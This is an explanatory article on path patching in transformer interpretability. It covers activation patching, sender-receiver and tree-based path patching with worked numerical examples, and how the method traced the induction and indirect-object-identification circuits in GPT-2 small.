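# Path patching, and why causal connections do not show what transformer components pass on

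## How transformer components write to and read from a shared vector

In path patching, a researcher runs a neural network on one input, replaces what one internal part passes to another with the value from a different input, keeps the other connections as they were, and measures how much the output changes. If it changes, the first part has a causal effect through the second, but the experiment does not show what information passed between them. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the technique in *Interpretability in the Wild* while working out how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, chooses between two names at the end of a sentence. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by the computations inside it. Even to state properly the question of what information one part passes to another, we need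 some knowledge of how the parts of a transformer, the architecture of GPT-2 and most language models since, connect.

### The residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives a probability for each possible next token. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) lists GPT-2's vocabulary size as 50,257 tokens.

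Between input and output the model keeps one vector per position, and in GPT-2 small that vector has 768 entries. It starts as the sum of an embedding for the token (a vector that the model learned for that vocabulary entry) and an embedding for the position. Twelve layers follow, each with an attention block and then an MLP block, a small feedforward network. Every block computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes its value at position $i$, on the way into some layer, as

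$$x_i = \text{emb}(t_i) + \text{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i),$$

where $t_i$ is the token, $c$ runs over all components in earlier layers, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is the vector that component $c$ added at that position. The equation is exact.

This view of transformers comes largely from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A component "writes" by adding a vector to the stream and "reads" by multiplying the stream by one of its own weight matrices. A vector written by the first layer is still present in the last unless a component in between adds its negative, and the paper reports hints that a few heads and neurons do roughly that. Space in the stream is scarce because a single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.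 Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so the logits are also a sum, with one term for each component and one for the initial embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this decomposition to measure how much each component contributes directly to a prediction.

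Before a block reads the stream, GPT-2 applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on everything in the stream, so a change in one component's output slightly alters how strongly the next block reads all the others. Researchers usually treat the standard deviation as fixed for a given input and fold the rest of the operation into the neighbouring weights, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers generally regard this as a good approximation.

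### Where a head attends and what it moves

An MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector that it writes. Attention blocks move information between positions. In GPT-2 small, each attention block has 12 heads that run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. The whole model has 144 heads.

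A head does two things, and its weights keep them apart. One is to settle how much weight each earlier position gets. From the stream at the current position the head computes a query, a vector of 64 numbers, and from the stream at every position up to and including the current one it computes a key of the same length. The dot product of query and key is that position's attention score, and a softmax over the scores gives weights that add up to one. The head's other operation is to fetch something from the positions with high weight. It computes a value vector at each position, averages the values using the attention weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix to get back to 768 dimensions. In symbols, head $h$ writes at position $i$ the vector

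$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \underset{j}{\text{softmax}}\left(\frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right).$$

The matrix $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ combines the query and key weights and determines where the head attends. The matrix $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ combines the value and output weights and determines what the head moves from those positions. Two heads could use the same QK matrix to attend to names, while one copies the names' spelling and the other copies only their place in the sentence.

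Both matrices are 768 by 768, but any information passing through them is reduced to 64 numbers. Each of a head's inputs therefore depends on at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. Except through layer normalisation, whatever another component writes into the remaining 704 does not affect that input.

A head computes its query, keys and values from the stream, so an earlier head can affect it through any of the three. For example, a head at the final "to" of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" might attend back to the two names.

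- **Query composition.** An earlier head writes something at "to", the later head's query changes, and its attention shifts from one name to the other.
- **Key composition.** An earlier head writes something at "Mary", the key there changes, and "Mary" attracts more or less attention.
- **Value composition.** An earlier head writes something at "Mary", the value there changes, and the later head carries different content to "to" with its attention weights as they were.

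Elhage and colleagues, who named query, key and value composition, point out that value composition differs in kind from the other two. When the attention weights are fixed, two value-composed heads are equivalent to a single operation, whose OV matrix is the second head's times the first's and whose attention pattern is the product of their patterns. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. Query and key composition cannot be reduced this way because they change the later head's attention pattern, which the softmax makes a nonlinear function of what the earlier head wrote.

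Current models use different versions of these components. Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, and DeepSeek-V3 replaces the single MLP with a mixture of experts, as Barez and colleagues note. These changes affect the computation inside a block, but the block still adds its output to the residual stream.

### The model as a graph

In a network without a residual stream, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so layer 2 can affect layer 9 only through layers 3 to 8. In a transformer, the input to layer 9 is a sum that includes layer 2's output as a separate term, so layer 9 can read that output directly. If layer 2 writes to the stream through a matrix $W_O$ and layer 9 reads from it through a matrix $W_I$, the product $W_I W_O$ describes how layer 9 responds to layer 2's output, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and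 colleagues call such products virtual weights.

We can therefore draw the model as a directed graph in which each component is a node, with an edge to every component that comes later in the computation. The graph has no cycles because no component feeds into an earlier one on the same pass. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they have no edges between them, but each has an edge to that layer's MLP block. A later head has three separate inputs, so it takes three edges from each earlier component.

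*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Of these, 28,512 join one head to another (66 pairs of layers × 144 pairs of heads × 3 inputs to each receiving head). Another 3,744 join heads with MLP blocks or the embedding, 78 run among the MLP blocks and the embedding, and 157 lead to the output. This count treats each component as one node across all token positions. Giving each component a separate node at each position makes the graph far larger, and its size then depends on the length of the prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports an average of about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and nearly 26 million in Llama-3-8B for sentences like the one about Mary and John.

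An edge in this graph means only that the architecture allows one component to influence another. Whether it does depends on the weights and the input. Two heads with 64 dimensions each can easily write to and read from parts of the stream that do not overlap, and a head may write nothing of interest on a given sentence. Researchers call a small subgraph that accounts for one behaviour a circuit. To find one, they have to discard nearly all of the graph's edges, which requires a behaviour they can measure.

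### A test sentence and a measure

Wang and colleagues studied indirect-object identification. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the name that appears once. They generated similar sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 English first names. Every name is a single token, so two versions of a sentence line up position by position.

Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same total, so the difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities and does not depend on any other word in the vocabulary. This is useful because GPT-2 small gave the correct name an average probability of only 49 percent over 100,000 examples, and much of the remainder went to words that were neither name. The model still ranked the correct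 name above the incorrect one in 99.3 percent of the examples. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John".

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) still includes the task among the six it uses to study newer models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. These models have between 234 and 1,188 components each.

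Experiments on the task need two inputs. The reference input is the sentence whose processing the researcher wants to explain. The counterfactual input is a variant that supplies replacement activations, which are the values that components compute on it. Wang and colleagues mostly used variants with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". These variants keep the grammar but remove any basis for a single answer.

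*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows for this same task that other variants isolate other information. If only the giver changes, from John to Mary, the correct answer becomes "John", and the answer's position in the first clause changes too. If the first two names also trade places, the answer is still "John", but it is now where "Mary" was before. A component that tracks only the answer's position gives the same output on this second variant as on the reference sentence, so an experiment that uses that variant will miss the component.

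### Activation patching and the route it leaves open

The simplest causal experiment on such a pair is activation patching. It takes three runs of the model.

1. Run the counterfactual input and store the output of the component under study, for instance one attention head at the final "to".
2. Run the reference input normally and record the logit difference.
3. Run the reference input again, put the stored output in place of the head's own, let the model compute everything after it as usual, and record the logit difference once more.

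The change between the second and third runs is the head's effect. Researchers repeat the procedure for each head, so Li and Subramani use a faster gradient-based approximation on larger models. Some experiments instead insert activations from the reference input into a run on the counterfactual one. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that researchers answer a different question with each direction and can find different components.

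Patching is more selective than setting the head's output to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value that the rest of the model may never have received in training, and zeroing removes everything the head wrote, including the information that the sentence is in English. The stored output comes from a real sentence with the same grammar, so patching changes only the information that differs between the two sentences.

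Wang and colleagues took four heads in layers 7 and 8 (of twelve, numbered 0 to 11) and replaced their outputs with those from sentences in which the two people swap roles, so that Mary does the giving. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16. The input still had John giving the drink, but the model now favoured "John" as the recipient almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". These four heads therefore carry something that affects the choice.

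Changing a head's output changes the residual stream for every later component, and each of those may then write something different. The altered vector could reach the unembedding directly and raise the logit of "John". It could also change the query, keys or values of a head in layer 9, or pass through an MLP block on the way, and all of these could happen together. Leaving token positions aside, each later MLP block doubles the number of routes from a head to the output, because every existing route can pass through the block or go around it. Each later attention layer multiplies the number by 37, because a route can enter any of 12 heads through its query, key or value input, or bypass the layer. A head in layer 8 therefore has 810,448 routes to the output, and activation patching gives one number for their combined effect.

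Activation patching can give exactly the same result for two models in which a head affects the output by different routes. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching head A changes the output C, and a later head B reads from A. In one model, A has no direct influence on C, and its whole effect runs through B. In the other, A writes to C directly, while B reads A's signal and boosts it or partly cancels it. Wang and colleagues designed path patching to distinguish these cases by letting the change in A reach only the components that the researcher selects.

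## What a path patch changes and what it leaves alone

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a head in layer 7 of GPT-2 small influences the answer by changing where a head in layer 9 attends. Both heads act at the final "to" of the sentence about Mary and John. The path runs from the output of the layer-7 head (the sender) to the query of the layer-9 head (the receiver). Activation patching would change the sender's output for all later components, while path patching changes it only for that query.

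### From one sender to one receiver

The procedure of Wang and colleagues takes four runs of the model.

1. Run the counterfactual sentence, with Alice, Bob and Charlie in it, and store every component's activations.
2. Run the reference sentence and store its activations too.
3. Run the reference sentence again, but give the sender its counterfactual output and hold every other head's output at the stored reference value. Let the MLP blocks and layer normalisation compute as usual. Record the query that the layer-9 head would compute from the resulting stream.
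4. Run the reference sentence once more, replace only that query with the recorded one, let everything after it compute normally, and record the logit difference.

The change in logit difference between the second run and the fourth measures the importance of the path.

The researcher keeps only one vector from the third run and discards the run's output. The other heads are held fixed because a head in layer 8 would otherwise take the altered stream as input and produce a different output, which would also affect the query. In the fourth run, the sender is back at its reference value, so no other component receives any change from it. The layer-9 head combines the new query with its ordinary keys and values, so the patch affects this head only by changing where it attends. Nothing after this head is held fixed, so the measured effect includes every route from it to the output.

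A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a head, or the residual stream after the last layer. When the receiver is that final stream, the procedure measures the sender's direct effect on the logits. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences. A receiver in layer 9 has 108 earlier heads to try as senders, and each needs its own third and fourth run.

The procedure also allows several receivers at once. The researcher records a new input for each separately and inserts them all in the fourth run. If one receiving head comes before another, a change in the earlier head cannot alter the later head's patched input, because the recorded value overwrites it. Path patching therefore ignores interactions among the receivers. Wang and colleagues give this as their reason for using plain activation patching when they swapped the outputs of four heads in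 layers 7 and 8, since the heads that read from those four depend on one another.

### What counts as direct

Since the MLP blocks recompute in the third run, a path that Wang and colleagues call "direct" passes through no other attention head but may still pass through the MLP blocks in layers 7 and 8. They chose to study only the heads and left the MLPs to later work. The model still did the task well when they replaced the output of any single MLP except the first with an average, but it failed when they replaced the outputs of all the MLPs after the first. So some effects that they attribute to a link between two heads may need MLP blocks to carry them.

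Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, kept this convention when they repeated the analysis on the larger GPT-2 Medium. Others are stricter. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) describes path patching as freezing every component that is not on the tested path. The survey by Barez and colleagues defines it for a single edge $e_{ij}$ from component $i$ to component $j$, as the difference

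$$s_{ij}(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[e_{ij} \leftarrow \tilde h]})),$$

where $M$ is a measure such as the logit difference and $\tilde h$ is the replacement activation on that edge. *APP* (2025) calls path patching one of the most widely used techniques for finding circuits, so a reader will meet the term often and has to check each time what the experimenters did with the MLPs. The two conventions can give quite different numbers for the same head, as an example below shows.

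### A separate copy of the input for every path

Wang and colleagues follow a change from one component to another. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths from the input to the output, in any network that can be drawn as a graph without cycles. Researchers can use sets of paths to state claims that they could not state using sets of components, such as that two layers both matter to the output but the later one does not use what the earlier one wrote.

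Paths share components, so if a node sends its output to two later nodes, changing that output affects both. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this by duplicating any node that sends its output to more than one later node, together with everything upstream of it, so that each later node has its own copy. They repeat this until no node sends its output to more than one other. The result is a tree with the output at its root and many copies of the input at its tips, one for each path. The tree computes exactly what the original network did if every copy receives the same input. Giving one copy the counterfactual input instead changes only what is passed along that copy's path.

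Their illustration is a network with two layers and skip connections (connections that carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output):

$$A = f_0(x) + x, \qquad y = f_1(A) + A.$$

Four paths lead from $x$ to $y$. A path can go through $f_0$ or around it, and then through $f_1$ or around it. Giving each its own copy of the input turns the formula into

$$y = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

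Suppose $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(a) = \max(0, a - 4)$, with reference input 2 and counterfactual input 1. On the reference input, $A$ is 6, $f_1$ adds 2, and the output is 8. On the counterfactual input, $A$ is 3, $f_1$ adds 0, and the output is 3. The table shows the output when only some of the copies receive the counterfactual input.

| Paths that receive the counterfactual input | Calculation | Output | Change |
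|---|---|---|---|
| none | $f_1(4+2)+4+2$ | 8 | 0 |
| $x \to f_0 \to A \to f_1$ | $f_1(2+2)+4+2$ | 6 | 2 |
| $x \to A \to f_1$ | $f_1(4+1)+4+2$ | 7 | 1 |
| both paths through $f_1$ | $f_1(2+1)+4+2$ | 6 | 2 |
| $x \to f_0 \to A \to y$ | $f_1(4+2)+2+2$ | 6 | 2 |
| $x \to A \to y$ | $f_1(4+2)+4+1$ | 7 | 1 |
| both paths through $f_0$ | $f_1(2+2)+2+2$ | 4 | 4 |
| all four | $f_1(2+1)+2+1$ | 3 | 5 |

Activation patching patches the node $f_0$ everywhere, which is the same as patching both paths through it, and gives an output of 4. Suppose $f_0$ is an attention head, $f_1$ is an MLP block, and a researcher wants to measure the head's direct effect on the output. Under the convention of Wang and colleagues, the MLP is recomputed, so the output falls to 4 and the direct effect is 4. If the researcher freezes the MLP instead, the output falls only to 6 and the direct effect is 2.

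### Why the effects do not add up

The two paths through $f_1$ have effects of 2 and 1 when patched separately, but patching them together gives 2, not 3. The function $f_1$ returns zero for any input of 4 or less, and patching the path through $f_0$ already lowers its input to 4, so lowering it further changes nothing. The path $x \to A \to f_1$ therefore has an effect of 1 when patched alone and 0 when patched after the other path. The separate effects of all four paths sum to 6, but replacing the whole input changes the output by 5.

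The direction of patching also matters. Suppose we start from the counterfactual run, whose output is 3, and restore paths to their reference values. Restoring $x \to f_0 \to A \to f_1$ alone raises the output to 4. Restoring $x \to A \to f_1$ alone leaves it at 3, so a researcher who worked only in this direction would conclude that the path has no effect. Restoring both raises it to 5. These results come from a single kink in one function, and a transformer has a nonlinearity in every MLP block and every softmax.

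Statisticians who study mediation, the question of how much of a cause's effect passes through some intermediate variable, have a term for the discrepancy. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) uses their decomposition for activation patching:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{pure indirect effect} + \text{pure direct effect} + \text{interaction}.$$

The pure indirect effect comes from restoring only the intermediate variable, and the pure direct effect from restoring everything else. In the example, restoring $f_0$'s output in the counterfactual run raises $y$ from 3 to 6, an effect of 3. Restoring everything else while leaving $f_0$ at its counterfactual value raises $y$ from 3 to 4, an effect of 1. The total effect is 5, which leaves 1 for the interaction. Patching $f_0$ in the opposite direction, from the counterfactual run into the reference run, gave an effect of 4, the sum of the indirect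 effect and the interaction. Both 3 and 4 are correct, so a paper that reports either as "the effect of the head" has to name the direction.

### Path-specific effects and nested interventions

Path patching measures path-specific effects, an idea that comes from earlier work on causal models. In 2001, the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined direct and indirect effects for causal models with random variables. As Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe his definition, a path-specific effect is found by sending a new input value along selected paths, keeping the old value on all others, and looking at the distribution of the outcome. Their patched network computes the same quantity if the old value is the reference input and the new value is the counterfactual input, except that a network is deterministic and so gives one output rather than a distribution. Medical researchers can only estimate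 such effects, because no patient can both take a drug and not take it. In a neural network, the experimenter can run both inputs and combine the activations at will.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues place the sender-receiver procedure in their theory of causal abstraction, which concerns when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. Their basic operation, the interchange intervention, runs a model on a base input and sets some variables to the values they take on a source input. A recursive interchange intervention takes these values from a run that already includes an intervention.

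A path patch nests one intervention inside another. The inner intervention runs the model on the reference input, with the sender set to its counterfactual value and a chosen set of variables frozen, and records the value the receiver computes. The outer intervention runs the model on the reference input again and sets the receiver to that value. These correspond to the third and fourth runs in Wang and colleagues' procedure.

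The experimenter chooses which components to freeze. Geiger and colleagues note that simpler experiments freeze nothing. The sender's change can then reach the receiver through any component in between, so the experiment measures the combined effect of all the routes. Freezing the other heads removes the routes through them, and freezing the MLPs too leaves only the direct edge.

### Patching one path to search, and all the rest to test

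Wang and colleagues patched paths to see which ones mattered. They started with the logits as the receiver and tried each head as the sender. They then made the inputs of the heads with a large effect the next receivers, and repeated this to work backwards through the model. A large change from patching a path is evidence that the path carries something the behaviour needs.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues mostly do the reverse. They start with a hypothesis, a list of paths they claim are important, and feed the counterfactual input to every other path. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly distinguish exploratory patching, usually of one component at a time, from confirmatory patching of many at once. The test is needed even after a careful search, because effects measured one by one do not determine the effect of changing all the discarded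 paths together.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate paths with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer raises the logit of "Prize" when the two words occur together. Activation patching shows that the model needs the embedding of "Peace", but not whether the head, the neuron, or both need it. To find out, a researcher can corrupt every path except three: from "Nobel" to the head, from the head to the neuron, and from "Peace" to the neuron. The model still predicts "Prize", so the head does not need "Peace". Heimersheim and Nanda add in a footnote that this does not yet confirm what information each path carries.

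For a hypothesis $H$, let $G(x_r)$ be the network's output on the reference input and $G_H(x_r, x_c)$ its output when the unimportant paths receive the counterfactual input. A function $\delta$ measures how far apart two outputs are, for instance by their absolute difference. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define the average unexplained effect as

$$\text{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\right],$$

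where the average runs over pairs of inputs. A perfect hypothesis scores zero. For scale they use the average total effect, which is what one gets by replacing the input altogether:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G(x_c)\big)\right].$$

The proportion explained is $1 - \text{AUE}/\text{ATE}$, expressed as a percentage. It is 100 percent if the list contains every path and 0 if the list is empty. It can also be negative, because when two paths push the output in opposite directions, patching just one can move the output further than replacing the whole input would.

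In the numerical example, with its single pair of inputs, the total effect is 5. The hypothesis that $x \to A \to f_1$ is unimportant leaves 1 of this unexplained, so it scores 80 percent. The hypothesis that $x \to f_0 \to A \to f_1$ is unimportant scores 60 percent. The hypothesis that neither path through $f_1$ matters also scores 60 percent, so a researcher who has dropped $x \to f_0 \to A \to f_1$ can also drop $x \to A \to f_1$ without lowering the score. The hypothesis that both paths through $f_0$ are unimportant scores 20 percent.

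All the unimportant paths receive the same counterfactual input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose this over drawing a different one for each path. Suppose three components all compute the same function and a later node averages them. With a shared counterfactual, the average is a value the network could really produce on that input, whereas three different counterfactuals give a blend that may match no real input and that later components may react to in unusual ways. Sharing also handles paths that cancel sensibly. If $f_0(x) = -x$ and the output is $f_0(x) + x$, each path has an effect on its own, but the two always sum to zero, so a shared counterfactual leaves the output unchanged. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but because sharing leaves only two inputs, the software can compute a repeated term once and store it.

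Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts of the form "The organization estimates that N-", with N between 0 and 100. The model tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. For each of the 144 heads, they replaced N along every path through that head and measured how much the output distribution changed. They then added heads to the important list, starting with the one that caused the largest change. The hypothesis recovered 72.8 percent with two heads on the list, one in layer 9 and one in layer 8, and 98.0 percent with eight. They counted all MLP blocks as important throughout, so the result concerns which heads pass on information about N, not how the model picks the next number.

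These percentages can mislead. A low average can hide large errors on a few inputs, on which the network may use a different mechanism. If $\delta$ compares losses (penalties for giving the true next token a low probability), a network that is usually right and confident has a very large loss when it receives the wrong input. The total effect is then so large that even a poor hypothesis scores near 100 percent. Some studies compare average performance before and after patching, so an improvement on one example can offset a decline on another. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues judged their own circuit with a measure that has this weakness.

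### Telling mediation from amplification

Path patching can distinguish the two models from Heimersheim and Nanda that activation patching could not. They call the model mediation when the upstream head acts only through the later one, and amplification or calibration when it also acts directly.

In the mediating model, the later head doubles the upstream head's output, and only the later head's output counts towards the final score. In the amplifying model, the later head copies the upstream head's output, and the score is the sum of both heads' outputs. If the counterfactual input lowers the upstream head's output from 4 to 2, the score falls from 8 to 4 in both models. If we instead patch only the direct path from the upstream head to the score and hold the later head at its reference value, the mediating model's score stays at 8, because the upstream head's output does not count directly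 towards it. The amplifying model's score falls to 6, because the upstream head contributes 2 and the later head still contributes 4.

If the later head partly cancels the signal, the direct effect is larger than the total effect. For example, if the later head writes minus half of what it reads, the score is 2 on the reference input and 1 after activation patching, a drop of 1. Patching the direct path with the later head fixed at −2 lowers the score from 2 to 0, a drop of 2. A researcher can compare the two drops to see that something downstream is compensating.

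Path patching distinguishes direct from indirect effects only for components that the experimenter freezes. Wang and colleagues do not freeze the MLP blocks, so if an MLP block relays everything a head writes, the head appears to act on the logits directly.

### Edges that many paths share

The sender-receiver procedure isolates the link between two components, but not a complete path from input to output. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to edge-patching methods in *IPE* (Isolating Path Effects). The message on an edge depends on everything upstream of the sender, and a change in the receiver's output spreads to everything downstream, so the edge's score covers all the complete paths that run through it. In GPT-2 small, even ignoring token positions, an edge from a head in layer 7 to the query of a head in layer 9 has about 36 trillion routes into it from the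 embedding and 10,952 out of it to the logits.

Brunello and colleagues isolate one path by passing a correction along it. For a path through components $a$, $b$ and $c$ to the output, let $x_a$, $x_b$ and $x_c$ be the inputs that those components receive on the reference run, and let $x'_a$ be the counterfactual input to $a$. They compute in turn

$$\Delta_a = f_a(x'_a) - f_a(x_a),$$
$$\Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b),$$
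$$\Delta_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta_b) - f_c(x_c),$$

and add only $\Delta_c$ to the final residual stream. Each component sees its normal input plus the correction from its predecessor on the path, and no component off the path sees any correction. In the numerical example, the path $x \to f_0 \to A \to f_1$ has a correction of −2 after $f_0$. The function $f_1$ then receives 4 instead of 6 and returns 0 instead of 2, a correction of −2 again, and the output is 6. This is the value that the copied tree gave. Brunello and colleagues acknowledge that the path contributions of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues agree with their own definition, so their objection applies to edge patching and to the sender-receiver form but not to path patching in general.

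They add a way to search for paths. The search starts at the logits, extends partial paths backwards one component at a time, and abandons any whose effect falls below a threshold. This assumes that a complete path never has a larger effect than the partial path at its end. The assumption fails when two upstream paths cancel. The partial path they share then shows no effect, so the search drops it, even though each complete path would have had an effect.

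In the indirect-object task on GPT-2 small, the search recovered 97.5 percent of the components in the circuit of Wang and colleagues and 47.6 percent of its edges. Brunello and colleagues also tested the method on a public benchmark, where a higher main score means that the circuit reproduces the model's performance better. On the same task, the method scored 2.24 for GPT-2, slightly below the 2.30 for plain edge patching. For the newer Qwen-2.5, it scored only 0.35, while edge patching scored 1.21. They suspect that their search found too few edges in Qwen-2.5, which is the deeper model.

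The benchmark accepts scores for edges, not paths, so each edge received the sum of the scores of all paths through it. In the numerical example, this rule would give the edge from $A$ to $f_1$ a score of 3, but patching the edge itself changes the output by 2.

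## Tracing paths in two known circuits: induction and indirect objects

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried their method, path patching, on a mechanism that already had an explanation. Elhage and colleagues had described how two attention heads together continue a repeated phrase, and path patching could measure how much of the heads' effect that description accounts for. Wang and colleagues started without an explanation and used path patching to find one.

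### Induction in a two-layer model

Given only "N", GPT-2 predicts common endings such as "athan" and "ancy". Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it assigns a much higher probability to "athan", which followed "N" earlier in the text. Researchers call this behaviour induction. Its simplest form needs one attention head in each of two layers.

1. At the first "athan", a previous-token head attends one position back and adds a vector to the stream that marks "N" as the preceding token.
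2. At the second "N", an induction head in the later layer forms a query for "N". The query matches the key at "athan", so the head attends there and copies "athan" to the output.

On this account, the induction head's key depends on the previous-token head, while its query comes directly from the token "N" and its value directly from the token "athan".

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the account on a small transformer with two attention layers, eight heads in each, and no MLP blocks. They used attention patterns to identify head 0.0 (layer 0, head 0) as the previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads. They measured how much patching changed the loss on the actual next token, using 100,000 passages of web text held out from training. The counterfactual input was another passage chosen at random. When every path through the two induction heads received it, the loss on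 a token changed by 0.702 on average. That change counts as 0% explained, so the percentages below describe the effect of these two heads, not the whole model's performance.

| Version of the hypothesis | Value | Query | Key | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal account | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| Plus the same tokens through all layer-0 heads | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| Plus a window of three recent tokens | – | – | – | 55.2% |
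| Plus paths for "parroting" | – | – | – | 73.5% |

The first three columns show the results of testing the claim about each input separately. The minimal account explains roughly half to two thirds of the effect for each input, but only 28.2 percent when all three claims are tested together.

One reason is that several heads in layer 0 attend partly to their own position. Such a head writes a transformed copy of the token at that position, and an induction head could have learned to read the token from that copy as well as from the embedding. The attention patterns suggested this. In path patching, adding the paths from the current token through each layer-0 head raised the score by 24 points for the query and 22 for the value.

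The key hardly improved. The same revision had removed all tokens before "N" from the key's inputs, on the assumption that the previous-token head needed only the token immediately before it. That head attends almost entirely to the previous token, but other heads, particularly head 0.6, attend to several recent tokens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that the model may also match longer sequences, so that a repeat of two or three tokens is better evidence than a repeat of one. The shortest window that worked well was three tokens.

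To see what their list missed, they patched the other paths into head 1.5 and measured the change in loss on each token. The loss tended to rise on words that had appeared earlier in the article, such as "Newport" and the first part of the surname "Batiste". They proposed that head 1.5 also does something simpler, which they called parroting, where it attends to earlier tokens that are likely to recur, whatever came before them, and copies them.

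The attention patterns fit this, since in one passage the head keeps attending to names such as "Brazil" regardless of context. The results on narrower sets of tokens fit too. The list of paths left 0.219 of a possible 0.907 unexplained where induction is useful, and 0.777 of 1.444 where it helps to copy some uncommon earlier word. (These figures use a different baseline from the 0.702 above and are best compared with each other.) To parrot a token, the head needs information about which token is at each position, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues added the paths that supply this to its key. That brought the score to 73.5 percent, leaving about a quarter of the effect of two of the model's 16 heads unexplained.

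### From the answer back to the names

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output of GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They patched each head's direct path to the logits at the final "to". Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, so these heads normally push the output towards "Mary". Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so these two push the output away from the right answer.

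Wang and colleagues needed other tests to learn what the heads do. On average, the three helpful heads put 59 percent of their attention on "Mary". The researchers also multiplied the residual stream at a name by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding, and checked whether that name had one of the five highest logits. It did in over 95 percent of cases for these three heads, and in under 20 percent for an average head. The researchers called the three heads name movers. The two harmful heads attend in the same way but write the negative of the name, and the researchers speculated that this protects the model from large losses when it is confidently wrong.

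Next they asked what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". They did not study the values, which seemed only to copy names, and expected little from the keys, since "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much information about the task. They therefore patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries. This identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, the same four whose outputs they swapped in the activation patching experiment described earlier. When they patched all four paths at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Since the four heads normally steer attention away from the subject of the second clause, Wang and colleagues named them S-inhibition heads. Later tests indicated that the heads pass on both the name to avoid and its position.

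The S-inhibition heads give about half their attention to the second "John". Patching their values had the largest effect of any of their inputs, and patching their queries had no significant direct effect. Four heads at the second "John" affected them through the values. Two of these, 0.1 and 3.0, attend back to the first "John" and are called duplicate-token heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to "went", the word after the first "John", as induction heads would.

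If 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, they should depend on previous-token heads through their keys at "went". Path patching found two such heads, 2.2 and 4.11. Wang and colleagues then ran the model on random tokens repeated once, where grammar could not help, and all six heads behaved as their names suggest. An induction head at the second "John" would ordinarily predict "went", but here the S-inhibition heads use its output as a signal that "John" is repeated and of where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the S-inhibition heads do this.

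The researchers knocked out the three name movers by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by just 5 percent. They repeated the path patching from heads to logits in this altered model and found another group, eight backup name movers, whose direct effects had been small before the knockout.

| Group | Heads | Found by patching paths to | Other evidence for the role |
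|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the logits | attend to "Mary"; OV matrix copies names |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | the logits, with opposite sign | attend to names; OV matrix writes their negative |
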